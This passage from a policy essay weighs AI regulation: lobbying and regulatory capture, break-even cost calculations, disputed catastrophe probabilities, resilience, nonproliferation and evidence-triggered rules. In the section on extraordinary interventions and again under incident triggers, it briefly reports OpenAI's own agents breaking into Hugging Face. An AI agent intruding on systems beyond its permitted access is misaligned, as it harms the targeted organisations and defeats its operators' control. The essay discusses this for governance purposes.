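A company seeking the kind of regulatory capture Stigler described would likely lobby for costly rules that apply to everyone, to keep out small rivals, while one seeking corrosive capture would likely try to avoid oversight by opposing rules or asking for weak ones that override stronger ones.

| **Episode** | **Effect on small rivals** | **Best fit** |
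|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose SB 1047 | Little direct effect, given the $100 million threshold | Weakening of rules |
| Anthropic asks for changes to SB 1047 | Little direct effect | Weakening, though it later favoured the bill |
| Large companies promote the ten-year moratorium | Relief from state laws | Weakening |
| Anthropic backs SB 53 | Spared the main duties | Neither, apart from a possible gain over large rivals |
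| Leading the Future's election spending | Relief from new rules | Weakening |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First | Depends on the laws that follow | Neither, so far |
| OpenAI calls for national rules | Depends on the details | Unclear |
| Zuckerberg opposes a national regulator | No new barrier | Weakening |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Mostly exempt | Mixed: new federal duties, but weaker state laws and a weak power to block models |

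None of these episodes is clearly a case of large companies seeking protection from small ones. The closest case came earlier, in 2023, when Altman suggested that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. A licence is the first thing Stigler would expect an industry to want. But Altman also said that the rules shouldn't burden smaller companies, and OpenAI later opposed SB 1047, which was much less strict.

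Many startups joined large companies in opposing SB 1047, partly because they feared that developers would stop releasing open models for them to build on. Sacks is right that rules for the largest developers can affect startups indirectly. These effects are a reason to look closely at how a law treats open models, but they don't show that Anthropic wanted to harm startups.

The episodes in which companies sought weaker regulation are not all capture either. The moratorium they promoted failed, so it does not qualify. The veto of SB 1047 is a stronger candidate because the industry opposed the bill. But several members of Congress and some academics also opposed it, and Newsom gave his own reasons for the veto. To establish capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to show that the bill served the public and that the companies' pressure did much to stop it.

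The lobbying record weakens the use of regulatory capture as an argument for leaving AI alone. Sacks wants a light federal standard to replace the state laws. Several of the largest companies have spent heavily to get something similar, and in 2025 they came close to getting the state laws suspended with nothing in their place. If a company's support were reason enough to reject a policy, the case against a light federal standard would be stronger than the case against SB 53.

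## Choosing rules while the danger is disputed

The two sides of the dispute about AI's dangers haven't persuaded each other, and a company's motives for lobbying don't show which side is right. Legislators still have to choose, even if they choose to pass no law. One approach is to ask how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a particular rule to do more good than harm.

### A break-even calculation

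A rule pays for itself if the harm it can be expected to prevent is worth more than the rule costs. The lowest chance of catastrophe at which this is true is:

break-even chance = yearly cost of the rule ÷ (share of the danger it removes × size of the harm)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion, about a fifteenth of what the American economy produces in a year. A demanding rule, such as approval before release, costs $10 billion a year, mostly because useful products arrive late, and it cuts the chance of the catastrophe by a quarter. A quarter of $2 trillion is $500 billion, and $10 billion is 2% of that, so the rule is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe without it is above 2% a year, or about 18% over a decade. A reporting rule that had the same effect for $50 million a year would be worthwhile if the annual chance were above 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

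A reporting rule would probably prevent much less, because it helps only if someone reads the report, recognises the danger and acts on it. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed effect.

| Share of the danger removed | Break-even chance per year, $10 billion rule | Break-even chance per year, $50 million rule |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.25% |
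| 0.1% | Never worthwhile | 2.5% |

A reporting rule that removes 1% of the danger is justified at a lower chance of catastrophe than an approval rule that removes 25% of it. But if the reporting rule removes only 0.1%, it needs a higher chance of catastrophe than the approval rule does, so low cost alone doesn't justify a rule. Someone who puts the chance at 1% a year should accept the reporting rule if it removes more than 0.25% of the danger, and the approval rule only if it removes more than 50%.

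Requiring AI companies to report to the government may cost less than $50 million. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a federal rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, that would have required about five companies to each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. This leaves out the cost of the tests described in the emails, which the companies mostly run anyway. Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on preparing for it. They argue that even if there were a 95% chance that the money spent on a measure would be wasted, the 5% chance of it doing some good would justify the spending "a thousand times over".

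With the figures used here, a $1 billion programme with a 5% chance of removing a tenth of the danger wouldn't be worth its cost. If the chance of the $2 trillion catastrophe is 1% a year, the programme prevents an average of $100 million in harm, a tenth of what it costs. Winter and Bullock have much larger stakes in mind, since they think AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

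A break-even calculation can justify almost any rule if the imagined loss is large enough. If the catastrophe would cost $2,000 trillion, nearly 20 years of the world's output, the $10 billion rule breaks even at an annual risk of 0.002%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they would give up on earth. The calculation is more useful for losses that have a plausible limit.

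### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting probabilities into the calculation. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers can count thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Forecasters have no comparable past events and no reliable model for human extinction caused by AI, so they rely on personal judgement.

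Those judgements differ widely. In a months-long tournament in late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and forecasters with strong records for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the forecasters gave numbers close to zero. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

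A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%. On one standard scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. Someone could therefore greatly exaggerate rare dangers and still have an excellent record over an entire career.

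This is a strong objection to using extinction estimates in the formula. It is weaker against estimates of a very expensive cyberattack, because forecasters can start from past worms and break-ins, although attackers, unlike asteroids, adapt. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replies in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that numerical forecasts also make people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI progress, such as when AI will reach a given test score.

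The objection also undermines confidence that the danger is negligible. If nobody has a sound basis for saying 10%, nobody has one for saying 0.001% either. AI has killed few people so far, but the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a very low estimate drawn from past deaths would describe current AI, not the future systems that people worry about. Someone who opposes the $50 million reporting rule because they think AI is safe is implicitly claiming that the chance of catastrophe is below the figure in the table, and needs evidence for that claim too.

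Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to know that the risk is negligible, but they are less cautious about some of their own predictions. In the same essay, they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about something that has never happened. They also find it hard to avoid numbers. When Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

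They answer the charge of one-sidedness by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify it, so high estimates of the danger need more scrutiny than low ones. That principle is reasonable for deciding whether to ban something, but it is about government power and provides no evidence about AI. It also has little bearing on measures that restrict almost nobody, such as hiring experts to test models.

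### Policies that help whoever is right

Narayanan and Kapoor offer two tests in place of probabilities in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The first is that a policy should still help, or at least do no harm, if its assumptions turn out to be wrong. The second is that governments should avoid restricting freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

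They don't think the two camps can simply compromise. Confining powerful models to a few companies might help contain an AI system far more capable than people, but it would also concentrate economic power and leave many defenders without good tools. Releasing models openly has the opposite advantages and drawbacks.

They prefer resilience, and they divide the policies that would build it into four groups:

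1. Protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press.
2. Improving governments' ability to respond, through research funding, technical staff and transparency requirements.
3. Preparing for particular dangers, with early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who adopt AI.
4. Spreading power more widely, through competition, openly released models and several regulators instead of one.

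They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control and recommend pursuing it cautiously. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued that restricting models becomes less practical as more developers become able to build them, but they presented adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

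Resilience against cyberattacks could mean using AI to search for weaknesses in hospital and school computer systems, and paying outside experts who report flaws. Resilience against biological attacks could mean requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order, which also works against attackers who don't use AI.

The test of reasonable rejection is harder to apply than it looks because it can support a restriction as well as oppose one. Reasonable people disagree about how harmful low doses of radiation are, yet governments limit exposure anyway. People who live near a danger also have a claim to freedom. If a company releases a model on the disputed belief that the model is safe, a hospital could reasonably reject the risk that the company imposes on it.

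### When an intervention is extraordinary

In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor set out more precisely what they oppose, in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, who thought AI's risks could justify "extraordinary" regulation. They describe three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, because it restricts people on the basis of expected harm, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
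- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as the developer of a tool that a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger its justification needs to be, especially if a less restrictive alternative exists. The export-control order that suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026 seems to have had all three. A licensing law passed by Congress might have the first two. California's SB 53 went through a legislature and doesn't let officials stop a release, so it is close to ordinary regulation.

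These marks work well for misuse but are less of an obstacle to rules on how companies test their own models. OpenAI was running its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a rule requiring better containment would restrict the company directly responsible and respond to harm that has already happened.

### Limiting who can have powerful models

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly against nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons policy for attempts to limit who can obtain a dangerous technology. For AI, these include requiring licences to build powerful models and banning their open release.

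Their argument is that AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium that is very hard to make or obtain. The main methods for building AI are widely known, and Narayanan and Kapoor think rivals can match the best models within months. To keep an ability from spreading for longer, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers could publish. If a new method then made training much cheaper, or someone stole a model, all these restrictions could fail at once. Meanwhile, more businesses would depend on the same few models and be exposed to the same weaknesses, as users of Microsoft Windows were when worms spread through it in the 2000s.

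In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The cost of reproducing an AI ability similarly falls quickly after someone first achieves it. Controlling the largest computing clusters can therefore limit who builds the newest models, but it can't permanently keep last year's abilities from criminals.

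Toner still values delay. She calls the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", which governments could use to repair weak systems. Keeping new models private for a while lengthens the buffer. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They think testing before release could give defenders more time if officials do it well. But Toner warns that her approach could fail if AI advances very fast, and she doesn't offer it as an answer to losing control of AI systems.

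#### The encryption example

Narayanan and Kapoor's best historical example is encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the 1990s the American government feared that encryption would help criminals hide from the police. The government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions. Encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping, so permanent restrictions would have made ordinary people less safe.

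American courts might object to similar restrictions on AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) finds that the Constitution significantly limits the government's power to license models or classify AI research as secret, and that freedom of speech may partly protect a model's algorithms or outputs.

The comparison is imperfect because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that can break into a network is useful for attack as well as defence. A mistaken restriction is also often easier to reverse than a mistaken release. The government corrected its mistake by lifting the export rules, which let the industry grow, but nobody could recall a model that millions of people had downloaded, or bring back the victims of an attack.

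That difference is a reason for temporary caution, though restrictions can also do permanent harm. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept countries burning dirtier fuels, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. They also note that regulations tend to be hard to change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that governments have sometimes taken on more power because of a new technology, as when dynamite terrorism contributed to the growth of FBI surveillance.

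### Defences that nobody pays for

Resilience looks attractive partly because Narayanan and Kapoor compare a well-run version of it with restrictions that governments would struggle to enforce. They acknowledge that building resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local governments to improve their systems. They think the federal government is bad at this sort of work and describe its record so far as "underwhelming".

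Suppose a national programme of defences would halve the danger, but there is only a one in five chance that Congress will fund it. The expected reduction in danger is then 10%, less than half of what the approval rule was assumed to achieve. A government could adopt both the programme and the rule. Delaying a release without repairing anything mostly postpones the danger, and repairs are more useful if attackers have to wait.

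Narayanan and Kapoor count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, and say that burdening the companies is "morally satisfying". Burdening them can also make economic sense, because a developer has less reason to consider the danger its model creates if taxpayers and hospitals bear the whole cost of defence. A fee on the largest developers could fund the repairs without stopping anyone from releasing a model.

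### Rules that wait for evidence

Legislators who can't agree on the danger might still agree on what evidence would change their minds. They could then pass a rule that takes effect only if that evidence appears, which Winter and Bullock call an if-then commitment. For example, a law might require stronger security and a delay before release once any model completes a realistic simulated cyberattack in at least half of its attempts.

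How well such a rule works depends heavily on its test. Suppose officials run the simulation ten times, and the attempts are independent. A model with a true success rate of 30% has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least five times and wrongly triggering the rule, while a model with a true success rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and wrongly avoiding it. Running more attempts would make both errors less likely. The law also has to stop companies from avoiding the rule by not running the test.

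A trigger can also become outdated. The $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would soon have done so if the bill hadn't been vetoed. Winter and Bullock point out that within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind one of the world's best reasoning systems. They would let an agency update such definitions, though they accept that this gives unelected officials more power.

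Incidents are a more obvious trigger because they show what happened outside a laboratory, but the government has to know about them. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* that Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, and that OpenAI identified its own models as the cause a few days later. LawAI mentions two earlier incidents that came to light only after the Hugging Face case: one in May involving the software service RubyGems, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. A rule triggered by incidents would have taken effect late if it had depended on public news.

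The largest problem is acting in time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2024 essay that it may be too late to act once there is concrete evidence of an existential danger. Suppose a test reveals a dangerous ability eight months before anyone can download a model that has it. If Congress then needs a year to pass a law, the law comes four months late. If Congress has already passed a law whose duties begin 60 days after the test, defenders get about six months of protection before the model can be downloaded.

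Even a law passed in advance needs people who can enforce it. Winter and Bullock estimate that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government has to start before it knows whether it will need them. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, an Oman Observer opinion piece by a veteran of counterterrorism and cyberdefence, argues that warning signs are often visible but nobody assembles them into a case strong enough to prompt action. Agreeing beforehand on what should trigger action would reduce the need to win that argument during a crisis.

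Evidence should also be a reason to remove rules. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticises proposals in Utah and Washington to make companion chatbots remind users, as often as every hour, that they are using AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and people may learn to ignore them. He wants laws to fund data collection and to expire unless legislators renew them. This is sensible, but he would also reserve intervention in frontier AI for "proven, empirical risks". A rule could still come in time to prevent a catastrophe if a test that demonstrates the danger counts as proof, but if proof requires a catastrophe, the rule can only help prevent another.

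### What both camps accept

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint essay with three of the authors of *AI 2027*, who expect AI to transform the world within a decade. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* shows that people can disagree about the long-term danger and still support many of the same measures:

- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and explain why they think their models are safe.
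- Independent auditors should examine models during training and when it ends.
- Information about safety incidents should reach the public quickly.
- Employees who report dangers, and outside researchers who look for them, should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should employ people who can test models and follow the industry.

The two camps also agree that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and that current systems shouldn't have autonomous control of critical infrastructure. Both think rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI systems could improve themselves into superintelligence.

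Some of these measures already exist in part. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers who warn of catastrophic risks, but according to Winter and Bullock it covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing those risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would mostly have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal conduct. A model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law, so Winter and Bullock favour a bipartisan federal bill that would protect people who report serious dangers, even when the danger involves nothing illegal.

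This agreement is encouraging, but the joint essay gives the views of only five researchers, who do not represent their whole camps or the companies that would have to comply. Six months later, Narayanan and Kapoor observed that the federal government had taken no concrete action on several of the shared proposals.

The shared measures are also mostly ways of finding out about danger. Suppose an auditor reports that a model due for release next week could help criminals shut down a power grid. Both camps would want the auditor to have had access to the model and officials to be able to understand the report. The joint essay doesn't say whether those officials should be able to stop the release, or what they should do if another company has already put a similar model online for anyone to download.
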